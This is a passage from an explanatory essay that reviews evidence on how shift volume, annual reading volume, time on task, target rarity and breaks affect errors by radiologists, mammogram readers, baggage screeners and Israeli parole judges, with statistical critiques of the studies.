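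Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The published rates imply roughly 96 errors in 60,000 examinations on shifts with 26 or fewer examinations, and 547 in 212,000 on busier shifts. Even after a strict correction for testing about 80 cutoffs, a gap this large would arise by chance well under 1% of the time.

The location of the cutoff is much less certain, and these data don't show that risk starts to rise at the twentieth or twenty-seventh scan. Searching for the best cutoff will produce one even if risk rises smoothly with every additional scan. The difference between shifts of 19 or fewer scans and shifts of 20 to 28 was not statistically significant, and the published figures suggest that only 30 to 40 of the 643 errors happened on shifts of 19 or fewer.

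Shift length probably pushes the estimate upwards. Evening shifts lasted six hours, weekday shifts nine, and weekend shifts between nine and twelve. A radiologist who reads 26 scans has less than 14 minutes for each in a six-hour shift and nearly 28 in a twelve-hour shift. Longer shifts also allow more scans, so if radiologists make more errors because they have worked for eleven hours, the analysis will attribute those errors to the number of scans. Weekend work is a related problem. An earlier study that drew on the same records, covered in Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*, compared 564 examinations that contained errors with a control group and linked errors to weekend work as well as to shift volume.

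Ivanovic and colleagues think busy shifts probably included more simple scans, such as normal head CTs, and fewer complicated MRIs. If so, radiologists made more errors on busy shifts despite having easier work, and the true effect of volume would be larger than it appears. On the other hand, a busy emergency department may send both more scans and sicker patients, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

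Another complication is that the study counted the scans a radiologist finished, not the scans the hospital assigned her. A radiologist who took particular care one day would read fewer scans and might also make fewer errors. That would be evidence for taking care, but we couldn't infer from it what happens when a manager shortens her list and she works at her usual pace.

Incomplete detection is potentially the most serious problem because it could bias the result in either direction. The paper cites reported rates of major radiology errors between 2% and 6%. Its own database recorded clinically significant errors in about 0.2% of examinations, so the department may have found a tenth of them or fewer. If it found 5% of errors on quiet shifts and 8% on busy ones, that alone would produce the difference between 1.59 and 2.58. This could happen if busy shifts included more emergency patients,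 whose doctors soon order another scan and notice what the first report missed. If colleagues were too busy to notice errors, the bias would go the other way.

Despite these problems, there is fairly good evidence that the hospital's radiologists made more errors per scan on busier shifts. The true increase could easily be much smaller or larger than the roughly 60% in the two-group comparison. The evidence for 19 to 26 as a safe limit is weak, even for this hospital.

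A limit would also be expensive. If the whole difference is real and a hospital cuts its shifts from 52 scans to 26, it would need about 38 shifts instead of 19 for every 1,000 scans, and would avoid roughly one error of the kind the database records. If the database records only a tenth of errors, the 19 extra shifts would prevent about ten, or roughly one for every two extra shifts. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much those errors harm patients, which the study doesn't measure.

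### Limits by the hour

Professional bodies in some countries recommend a maximum reading pace. According to Ivanovic and colleagues, the Royal College of Radiologists in Britain recommended in 2012 that a radiologist interpret at most six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or two if they are complex. The Japanese College of Radiology recommended a maximum of four an hour in 2022. The American College of Radiology has issued no such guideline.

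Over a nine-hour day without breaks, the British guideline would allow up to 54 examinations, or 18 complex ones, and the Japanese guideline 36. The proposed limit of 26 is just under three an hour. In a survey of the heads of 42 academic neuroradiology divisions, the average answer for the best shift volume was between 25 and 33. Those heads presumably know the work well, but their answers are opinions and don't provide independent evidence about errors.

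An hourly limit has the advantage of adjusting for shift length, so a twelve-hour Saturday has a higher total limit than a six-hour evening. It protects the time available for each case but doesn't prevent a radiologist from reading at a comfortable pace for fourteen hours. The British distinction between complex and other scans also matters because, without it, a radiologist could satisfy the rule by reading simple scans quickly all morning and leaving the difficult ones for a colleague.

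### Smaller studies with better checks

Allegretto's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* describes a study in which Ömer Kasalak and colleagues at the University of Groningen examined 49 errors in CT reports, all from office hours. On the days they made the errors, radiologists did 21% more work than their own daily average, weighted by the type of examination. In 15 of the 49 cases, their workload was lighter than usual.

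This result has the same weakness as the teleradiology figures. Radiologists read more scans on heavy days, so more errors fall on those days even if the risk per scan stays the same. If the standard deviation of a radiologist's daily workload is 20% of her average, this effect alone would make error days about 4% busier than normal. If it is 46%, the effect would account for the entire 21%. The study has only 49 errors and no error rate per scan, so it adds little to the case for limits. Errors also did not become more frequent over the day, although an office day barely reaches the hours when the teleradiologists' errors peaked.

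More recent studies have also been small, but some have searched much more thoroughly for errors. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists in Shanghai. A senior radiologist checked every report before the hospital released it. Two others then reviewed the changes and excluded those that affected only the wording. The seniors had made meaningful corrections to 23% of the reports, about a hundred times the rate at the American teaching hospital. Much of that gap must come from the juniors' inexperience and a broader definition of an error, but some surely comes from checking every report.

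| Period | Reports per hour | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Day, 8 a.m. to 11 a.m. | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| Day, 11 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| Night, 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| Night, 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. | 10.3 | 19.0% |

On both shifts, corrections became less common as the pace slowed, even though the juniors had been working for longer. That fits the idea that pace matters more than hours worked, but only loosely. Late at night the pace dropped by two-thirds and the correction rate fell by four percentage points, while a much smaller drop in pace during the day came with a fall of nearly seven points. The type of scan also changed over the shift. The seniors, who were on duty too, may have corrected less as they grew tired, which would make the juniors' later reports look better than they were.

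In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, a study of trainees on night duty, consultants disagreed with 144 of 993 provisional reports (14.5%). In 5.6% of reports, the disagreement was serious enough to alter the patient's treatment. A study of shift volume needs similarly thorough checking, but this one covered only 21 shifts. To compare quiet and busy shifts reliably, a hospital would have to check a random sample of scans from hundreds of shifts, using reviewers who didn't know how busy each shift had been.

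### Mammograms read in a year

Breast screening provides much better evidence about annual volume. Readers look at mammograms (breast X-rays), mostly from women without symptoms, and either clear each woman or recall her for more tests. Screening programmes record who was recalled and who turned out to have cancer, so researchers can count false alarms as well as cancers found.

The number of mammograms radiologists are required or advised to read varies widely. American rules require 960 over two years, or 480 a year, according to Rosenberg and Seidenwurm's 2019 editorial, *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs*. European programmes require or recommend between 3,000 and 5,000 a year. Britain's minimum of 5,000 was originally based on expert opinion. A European Commission group suggests a range of 3,500 to 11,000, according to *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on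 radiologists' preferences*. The survey also found that a third of respondents either had no national guidelines or didn't know of any screening recommendations.

The English screening programme offers a large test of the British minimum. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) covered 759 readers and 6.1 million women over three years, and counted only the decisions each person made as first reader, since second readers often know what the first one thought. Its statistical model gives these estimates:

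| Mammograms read per year | Women recalled, per 1,000 | Cancers detected, per 1,000 | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 58 | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 53 | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 45 | 7.7 | 17.0% |

For radiologists who read 15,000 cases a year, the estimated number of recalls was 38 per 1,000 women, and about 20% of the recalled women had cancer. Compared with a radiologist who reads 2,000 cases a year, one who reads 15,000 would recall about 20 fewer healthy women per 1,000 and find about as many cancers.

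High-volume readers found the same number of cancers with fewer false alarms, which suggests better discrimination. If they had merely raised their decision threshold, they should have found fewer cancers. They also missed fewer cancers that a colleague then caught (0.46 per 1,000 women at 15,000 mammograms a year, compared with 0.97 at 2,000), but this measure depends on whom each reader worked with and how the clinic settled disagreements.

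These numbers may leave out a harm of recalling fewer women, because the study did not follow up "interval" cancers, which both readers missed and which appeared before the next screening. Another British study, of more than five million screening episodes, found about one fewer interval cancer for every 80 to 84 additional recalls. If that ratio applied to individual readers, 20 fewer recalls per 1,000 women would mean one more interval cancer among roughly 4,000 women. By contrast, a larger analysis of English data found that recalls above a certain rate led almost entirely to false alarms and a few extra early, low- or intermediate-grade tumours.

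Norway's screening programme counted missed cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume?* reports a study by Solveig Roth Hoff and colleagues of 121 radiologists and about 2.3 million examinations. Estimated sensitivity rose only from 87% at 100 mammograms a year to 90% at 10,000, while the false-alarm rate before colleagues discussed the case fell from 5.3% to 3.6%. Radiologists found 4.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations at 10,000 a year and 3.9 at 18,000. Hoff's team concluded that 4,000 to 10,000 a year was best. The evidence for the lower limit is stronger than for the upper one, because very few radiologists read more than 10,000.

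In the United States, where volumes are much lower, the pattern is similar. Diana Buist and her colleagues compared how many mammograms 120 radiologists read in one year with their accuracy in the next. The radiologists caught 85% of cancers on average, and those who read more mammograms did not catch a significantly larger share. Those who read the fewest raised significantly more false alarms. According to the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2011), Buist argued for raising the American minimum to 1,000 or 1,500 screening mammograms a year and adding a minimum number of diagnostic mammograms, which investigate a symptom or a suspicious result.

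Findings in the wider literature are mixed. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no link between annual volume and sensitivity, five that found a positive link and one that found a curved relationship. For specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly clear, it cites five studies that found no significant link, five that found a positive one, one that found a curved relationship and one that found a negative link. Many of these studies had few readers, which makes a modest effect easy to miss, and the large English and Norwegian studies deserve more weight than a simple count would give them.

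### Why practice might reduce false alarms but not misses

A reader could improve at clearing healthy women without finding more cancers, probably because she gets far more feedback on the first task than on the second.

An American radiologist who reads 480 screening mammograms a year will see only about two women with cancer, since there are three to five cancers per 1,000 mammograms. If she misses 15% of them, she will miss about one every three years, and she may never hear about it. At typical American rates, she will also recall more than 40 healthy women a year, and she can learn from the follow-up tests what each suspicious finding was. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm suggest that reviewing recalled cases teaches readers mainly about false alarms, and that detecting cancer depends on good initial training and enough time to read. They propose mixing known cancers into a reader's normal work,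 or giving her practice sets with many cancers, so that she doesn't need decades to see enough of them.

If feedback is what improves performance, radiologists who do the follow-up tests on women they have recalled should do better than those who leave the tests to a colleague. Buist, Anderson and Smith tested this with 96 American radiologists in *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance* (2014). Those who followed up more than 50 of their own recalls a year caught 87.0% of cancers, compared with 81.1% for those who followed up 25 or fewer. But they also had a higher false-alarm rate, at 10.3% compared with 6.7%.

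Both groups have a d′ of about 2.4, so the radiologists who followed up more of their own cases were no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, at least on these averages, although they were more willing to recall patients. Recalling more patients may still be the right choice, since a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary test. Buist and colleagues take these results as support for the idea that feedback improves screening, but a programme could get the same result by asking readers to lower their threshold for recall.

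### Practice or selection

High-volume readers could be better because practice has improved them, or because managers give more work to readers who are already good and those readers take on more themselves. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* raises both possibilities, and a third: people who read more may work in longer uninterrupted sessions, which some research has linked to fewer false alarms. The study compared different readers at one point in time and had no data on their years of experience, so it couldn't separate these explanations.

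Buist used one year's volume to predict the next year's accuracy, which rules out the possibility that an unusually good year led directly to more work in that same year. It doesn't rule out the possibility that consistently good radiologists get more work. A radiologist who was good in 2004 was probably good in 2005 as well, and may have had a full list in both years for that reason.

The evidence is strongest for the benefit of early practice. In Norway, readers who had read 500 screening mammograms in the programme had a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. The rate fell to 3.6% by 20,000 mammograms, then slowly to 3.2% by 100,000. It's hard to attribute the steep early drop entirely to managers' choices, because everyone starts at zero and many of the same people are included at the higher counts. Some of the drop could still come from weaker readers leaving. A Norwegian radiologist with the median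 annual volume would take about four and a half years to reach 20,000 mammograms, while an American who read only the legal minimum would take more than forty.

Eleven years of breast MRI at a single centre provide similar evidence. *How Does Diagnostic Accuracy Evolve with Increased Breast MRI Experience?* found that for each extra year a radiologist had been reading these scans, the odds that a suspicious finding would prove to be cancer or a high-risk growth rose by about 5%, or 61% over ten years. Better scanners could also have contributed, and the study measured experience in years rather than scans.

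Another approach is to give every radiologist the same cases, so that good results can't come from having easier patients. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who routinely read mammograms correctly cleared 66% of the readings from healthy women, compared with 56% for the seven who didn't. Both groups caught about 85% of cancers. These results match those from real screening, but they can't rule out selection either, since people who are good at mammography may be more likely to make it their regular work. A small pilot, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, found the reverse. Readers with 20 or fewer cases a week correctly cleared 75% of healthy women, compared with 59% for readers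 with 101 to 200.

The most convincing test would follow the same readers as their annual volume changed for reasons unrelated to their skill, as Frakes and Wasserman followed patent examiners through their promotions. For example, a clinic might close, which would raise the volume of readers at the nearest one. Until someone runs such a test, the most reasonable view is that practice reduces false alarms considerably at the start of a career, and that selection accounts for an unknown part of the difference between experienced readers who read 5,000 mammograms a year and those who read 15,000.

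### Too many today, too few this year

The findings on shift volume and annual volume are compatible, because a radiologist can have heavy days and still read few cases a year. A radiologist who reads 80 mammograms a day on 25 days a year reads 2,000 in total, while one who reads 40 a day on 200 days reads 8,000. If heavy days and lack of practice both do harm, the first radiologist is exposed to both.

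The evidence on annual and per-shift volume also concerns different mistakes. High annual volume is associated mainly with fewer false alarms, while the neuroradiology study reports only an overall error rate, with no separate figure for false alarms. A radiologist could therefore get better at dismissing harmless shadows over a year of heavy reading and still overlook more tumours on her busiest days.

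A very high annual volume can require a high daily one. Norwegian radiologists seemed to find fewer cancers at 18,000 mammograms a year, which is about 82 a day for someone who works 220 days. That daily load could explain the drop, but the study grouped radiologists by their yearly totals and couldn't show whether their busiest days caused it.

A hospital can increase the number of mammograms each radiologist reads per year without paying for more reading days, but reducing the number each reads per day requires more days. Suppose twelve radiologists share 24,000 mammograms a year, each reading 80 a day on 25 days. If three radiologists did all the reading at the same daily pace, each would read 8,000 a year and the total would stay at 300 days. Reducing the daily number to 40 would raise the total to 600 days. Concentrating the work has drawbacks, though. The hospital would struggle if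 one of the three fell ill, and radiologists in Buist's data who did mostly screening and little diagnostic work caught fewer cancers.

A yearly limit is a poor way to prevent overload. Under the European range, a radiologist could read 200 mammograms a day on 55 days and stay within the yearly limit of 11,000. To protect patients, the hospital would also need a daily or hourly limit, and the research doesn't yet show where to set it.

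## Time on task and the search for rare errors

A radiologist who reads only 200 mammograms a day could still read them all in one sitting, which safety rules would prohibit in some other screening jobs. Airport baggage screeners must take a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and British guidance for cervical screening calls for one every 10 to 15. These rules are based on the assumption that people watching for something rare detect less of it the longer they go without a break, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*.

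### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force noticed that radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced this decline in a laboratory. His observers, also from the air force, spent two hours watching a hand move around a dial one position at a time, and had to report whenever it jumped two. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the observers' performance dropped after half an hour, and that Mackworth recommended 30 minutes as the limit for tasks that need constant vigilance. Hundreds of studies of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, have followed.

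Professional review is unlike Mackworth's task in several ways. The double jump was over in a moment, so an observer who looked away had no second chance. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so she can look again, slow down when her mind wanders, or stop for coffee. The clock also looked the same for two hours, while every mammogram is different. Nobody came to harm if an observer missed a jump, and people who know they are in an experiment may not try as hard as they would at work. Experience could also help, since experienced operators reviewing a test film were less prone to the decrement.

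The few studies in real workplaces suggest that control over the pace is especially important. Sixteen radar operators showed no decline in performance over time when researchers mixed simulated targets into live air traffic. At an international airport, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, stopping when they liked, caught as many simulated threats as those who worked for the usual 20 minutes. But the screeners' performance declined with time when the bags came quickly. Only 22 screeners took part, so the result justifies caution about fast streams but does not give a reliable estimate of the effect.

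### Reading the batch backwards

In English breast screening, two people read each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women and in the same order. If attention fades, both readers will perform worst on the same women's mammograms. One reader could instead start from the end, so that at least one reader is fresh for each woman near either end of the batch.

Suppose that two readers each miss 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 20% in the second, and that their misses are independent. If they read in the same order, both will miss 1% of the cancers in the first half and 4% in the second, or 2.5% overall. If they read in opposite orders, both will miss 10% of 20%, which is 2%.

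Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested the idea in a randomised trial at 46 English screening centres, with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women. For each of 37,688 batches, software randomly chose whether the two readers worked in the same order or in opposite orders. In some same-order batches both readers worked backwards, so readers couldn't tell from the order which group a batch was in.

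| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Women on whom the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Disagreements between readers did not become more common, as they should have if fresh readers were catching what tired ones missed. At most centres the second reader could look up the first one's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but detection rates were also nearly the same (0.88% and 0.87%) at the 16 centres that kept the first decision hidden.

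The trial is good evidence that reversing the order doesn't help much, but weaker evidence that attention doesn't fade. In the example above, each reader's miss rate doubles halfway through the batch, yet reversing the order raises the number of cancers found by only about 0.5%. The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise of about 6%. Fading attention could produce a rise that large if tired readers all tended to miss the same cancers. For instance, if every reader missed one cancer in ten, and all tired readers missed another one in ten that fresh readers found, reversing the order would raise the share found from 85% to 90%.

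Comparing cases early and late in a batch is a more direct test. The first reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the fortieth case as at the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05), but her recall rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, however, which is about when Mackworth's observers began to perform worse.

### Two hundred mammograms without a break

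Readers often go straight from one batch to the next. For their 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's time stamps to join batches when a reader went less than 20 minutes between decisions. The resulting runs included up to 200 women, and the data covered 360 readers and more than a million women. They also counted 2,046 interval cancers from the three years after screening, so they could estimate sensitivity as well as the number of cancers detected.

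| Women read since the last break | Share recalled | Average seconds per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 4.66% | 73.7 |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 |

As they worked through a batch, readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, while sensitivity didn't change significantly. When two readers worked through the same batch in opposite directions, both recalled fewer women as they went on, which helps to rule out the possibility that the women at the front of each batch looked more suspicious. The pattern also held when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, so it doesn't come from quick, lenient readers choosing to work longer.

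The finding on missed cancers is less reassuring than the one on false alarms. For every five additional women, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women that factor applies 40 times, so the best estimate is that the detection rate falls by about 8%, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 21% to a rise of 3%. A reader who caught 80% of cancers at the start of a session might catch 74% by the end, or as few as 63%.

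Norwegian data point to a real but small loss. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. In the raw figures, sensitivity fell from 93% for the first three cases after a break to 84% beyond the sixty-sixth. Much of this could be an artifact, because the first three cases also contained nearly twice as many detected cancers per thousand. The researchers suspect that staff who had noticed something worrying sometimes alerted the radiologist, who then read those cases first. They excluded the first three cases and adjusted for the time of day and the day of the week:

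| Position since the last break | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.8 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.8 |

The d′ values in the last column, calculated from these averages, hardly change. The Norwegian radiologists seem to have stayed just as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but to have wanted more evidence before flagging it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues interpret the English readers' results the same way, since their d′ also stayed steady while their threshold rose. The Norwegian sensitivity figures are too high in absolute terms because Backmann and colleagues could count a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it.

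The English and Norwegian studies differ more in the certainty of their estimates than in the size of the effect. In Norway, the detection rate fell by about 10% between the tenth and the two-hundredth case, close to the English best estimate of 8%. The Norwegian team reports a decline, while the English team reports no significant loss of sensitivity.

Faster reading probably explains only a little of the Norwegian decline. Median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 seconds at the 150th, and the researchers attribute about 17% of the effect on cancers detected to this change.

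Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend that screening programmes let readers examine up to 200 women's mammograms without interruption. For every 1,000 women, a reader at the end of such a session would recall about 14 fewer than at the start. The best estimate is that she would also find roughly 0.6 fewer cancers, but the true figure could be anywhere from a small gain to a loss of more than 1.5. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many unnecessary recalls a programme would accept to find one more cancer. A second reader would catch some of the missed cancers, so the loss is a greater concern in programmes with only one reader per mammogram.

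The results don't justify sessions longer than those studied. The English analysis left out everything after the 200th woman, or two hours of reading at the median pace of 36 seconds per woman. Readers also chose when to stop. If they took a break whenever they felt their attention slipping, the longest sessions would come mostly from days when they felt alert, and a manager who made everyone read 200 in a row might see worse results. We also can't infer much from two hours of reading about the tenth hour of a shift, around the time when the teleradiologists' major errors peaked.

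### Later hours and more false alarms

In a study of 3D mammography, by contrast, recalls became more likely later in the day. A 3D mammogram is more tiring to read than a standard 2D one because it has hundreds of thin slices instead of four images. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University looked at 97,671 screening examinations, about 40,000 of them in 3D, read by 18 radiologists in 2018 and 2019. Allegretto's *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls* reports that the odds of recall after a 3D examination rose by 7% with each later hour.

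Less experienced radiologists accounted for most of the increase. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports a rise of 11.5% an hour for those with five years' experience or less, and no evidence of an increase for more experienced radiologists. Compounded over eight hours, a rise of 11.5% an hour would take a radiologist from recalling 6% of women at nine in the morning to recalling about 13% at five in the afternoon.

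Bernstein's team suggest that junior radiologists compensate for their fatigue by recalling more women. This is plausible, and would mean that fatigue can lower a reviewer's threshold as well as raise it. *AuntMinnie's Could DBT help with caseload-related fatigue during pandemic?* describes a later conference report from the same group, in which the time-of-day effect shrank when the pandemic reduced the number of scans.

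But the study measured time of day rather than time on task. A radiologist reading at four o'clock may have just returned from a break, and the women whose scans she reads then may differ from those in the morning. The less experienced group had only nine radiologists, so a few of them could have strongly influenced the results. The contrast between 3D and 2D mammograms is also weak. Among the less experienced radiologists, the odds of recall rose by about 9% an hour for 2D, which is close to the 3D figure, although the 2D increase wasn't statistically significant.

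Other research on the time of day doesn't settle the matter:

- In Norway, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2020), in *Time of day and mammographic reader performance*, found that sensitivity fell gradually through the day and false alarms became less common, the reverse of the change in 3D recalls.
- *Does time of day influence cancer detection and recall rates* (2017), which covered 222,577 women in the English Midlands, found the lowest recall rate between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m. and the lowest cancer detection rate between 1 a.m. and 9 a.m.
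- *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* gave 69 radiologists the same 50 mammograms at different hours. Each radiologist read at only one hour, so differences between people could have hidden a modest effect.

A manager can't infer from these studies whether a tired reader will flag too much or too little. Experience, the type of image and the reader's usual threshold may all affect the answer.

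### When almost every case is fine

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have just started work. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched simulated baggage X-rays. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing one dropped from 50% to 1%.

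It can be sensible to demand more evidence for something rare. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, signal detection theory gives the threshold that produces the fewest errors. Measured in standard deviations above the midpoint between the good and bad groups, it is:

threshold = ln[(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] / d′

At a prevalence of 50% this is zero. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.6 it rises to about 1.8 at a prevalence of 1%. Suppose she reviews 10,000 cases, of which 100 are bad:

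| Threshold | Bad cases missed | Good cases wrongly flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Fewest total errors | 70 | 10 | 80 |

The reviewer makes far fewer mistakes if she raises her threshold, but she misses seven times as many bad cases. That trade-off is good if the two kinds of mistake matter equally, but very bad if a miss means an untreated cancer or a bomb on an aeroplane. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, she should leave her threshold at the midpoint.

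Experiments mostly support this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their discrimination did not change consistently. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Professionals didn't differ reliably from novices.

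People may also give up searching sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe's model of visual search has one threshold for calling something a target and another for ending the search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people looked at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer.

The best test in ordinary medical work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory, where half showed cancer.

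The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the difference, since the laboratory session took about three hours and should, if anything, have made them more tired.

The size of the effect is less certain. The radiologists knew they were taking part in a study when they were in the laboratory, and may have searched differently for that reason. A higher threshold in the clinic should also have reduced false alarms there. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Calculated from these averages, d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may also have been less able to distinguish cancers from normal cases in the clinic,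 though it's hard to tell with only 50 cancers.

Feedback can strengthen the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after each case whether they had been right. When most cases are good, nearly all of this feedback confirms that clearing the case was correct, so reviewers learn how rare bad cases are. Without feedback, the shift is usually smaller, and in some classification tasks it reverses, with people including more borderline cases in a category as clear examples become rare. Reviewers who seldom learn the outcome of their decisions may therefore show a weaker effect than laboratory experiments suggest.

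Rest may not help, because a reviewer who returns to the same stream still has good reason to expect that the next case is fine. Researchers have had little success with other measures. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe's group, which included slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of cases with many targets, along with feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they lowered the threshold. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted targets and found that they didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

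The prevalence effect may explain some of what looks like a vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that as a session goes on, mammogram readers search for less time and demand more evidence, as people do when targets are rare. English readers began by recalling about 5% of women after a night away from work and 4.7% after breaks as short as 20 minutes, so a short break seems to undo only part of the adjustment. No one has yet shown that changing expectations cause the drift, but they would explain why discrimination holds steady.

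The fall in refusals in Anthropic's test of permission prompts could likewise be due to time on task or to the rarity of dangerous commands, because testers who had reached fifty prompts had also seen a long run of harmless ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the sessions equally long and varying the number of dangerous commands in each. If testers still became less likely to refuse in sessions with more dangerous commands, time on task would be the more likely cause.

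## Parole decisions and judges' meal breaks

The best-known study of tired reviewers, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), found that Israeli judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of a session and almost none by its end. The rate returned to about 65% after the judge stopped to eat. The pattern was similar but much smaller among mammogram readers, who became less willing to recall women for tests as a session went on. A short break seemed to undo part of that change.

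The finding became famous as the "hungry judge" effect. Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the paper for its journal, retold it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes how legal writers now cite it to argue for automated aids to judges' decisions. But critics have argued since 2011 that much of the pattern may come from how the boards scheduled their hearings.

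### What the judges did, and three assumptions

Danziger and his colleagues recorded 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days. The judges had more than 22 years' experience on average and presided over two parole boards, which together handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. On each board, a criminologist and a social worker advised the judge. About 78% of the cases were requests for parole, and the rest were requests to change the conditions of parole or imprisonment, for example by removing a tracking device. A judge decided between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each.

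Judges stopped for a mid-morning snack after eight cases on average, and for lunch after another eleven, which split the day into three sessions. The share of requests they granted fell within each session, even after the researchers controlled for the severity of the offence, earlier imprisonment, time served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to.

The researchers suggest that the judges were mentally depleted. Depletion theory holds that making decisions uses up a limited mental resource, which rest or food restores. In the *status quo* version of the theory, people low on this resource tend to leave things as they are, which for a parole judge means keeping the prisoner in prison. Refusing parole is also less work. Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and had written verdicts averaging 90 words, compared with 5.21 minutes and 47 words for unfavourable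 ones.

Danziger and colleagues are more cautious than many people who cite them. They acknowledge that they can't separate food from rest, since every break included a meal, and that they never measured the judges' moods or mental resources. Their explanation also needs three assumptions:

1. The order of the cases has nothing to do with how strong they are.
2. The timing of the breaks has nothing to do with the cases either.
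3. Judges who have made many decisions since their last break fall back on refusing.

If the order of the hearings and the timing of the breaks are both unrelated to the cases, a prisoner's place in the queue must be affecting the rulings, and depletion is one possible reason.

The drop in favorable rulings to nearly zero also depends on few cases. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) obtained the original data and report in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* that three-quarters of the rulings came from the first seven positions in a session. Only the longer sessions contributed rulings to the far end of the graph.

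### Who went last

According to the original paper, a case's place in the day's order depended, with rare exceptions, on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited where they couldn't see the hearings, so they didn't know how many cases had gone before or whether the judge had just eaten. When the researchers surveyed lawyers and board members afterwards, neither group was aware that the order made a difference.

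Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners who had a lawyer. If each prison's cases end with the prisoners who have no lawyer, and every break falls between two prisons, the grant rate will fall before each break and jump after it even if the judge never tires.

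Legal representation can't explain the whole drop. Even if every prisoner with a lawyer went before every prisoner without one, on these figures the fall would be 20 points, from 35% to 15%, which is less than a third of the original 65-point drop. But lawyers with several clients could also choose which to present first, and they may have started with the strongest cases, which would have added an unknown amount to the drop.

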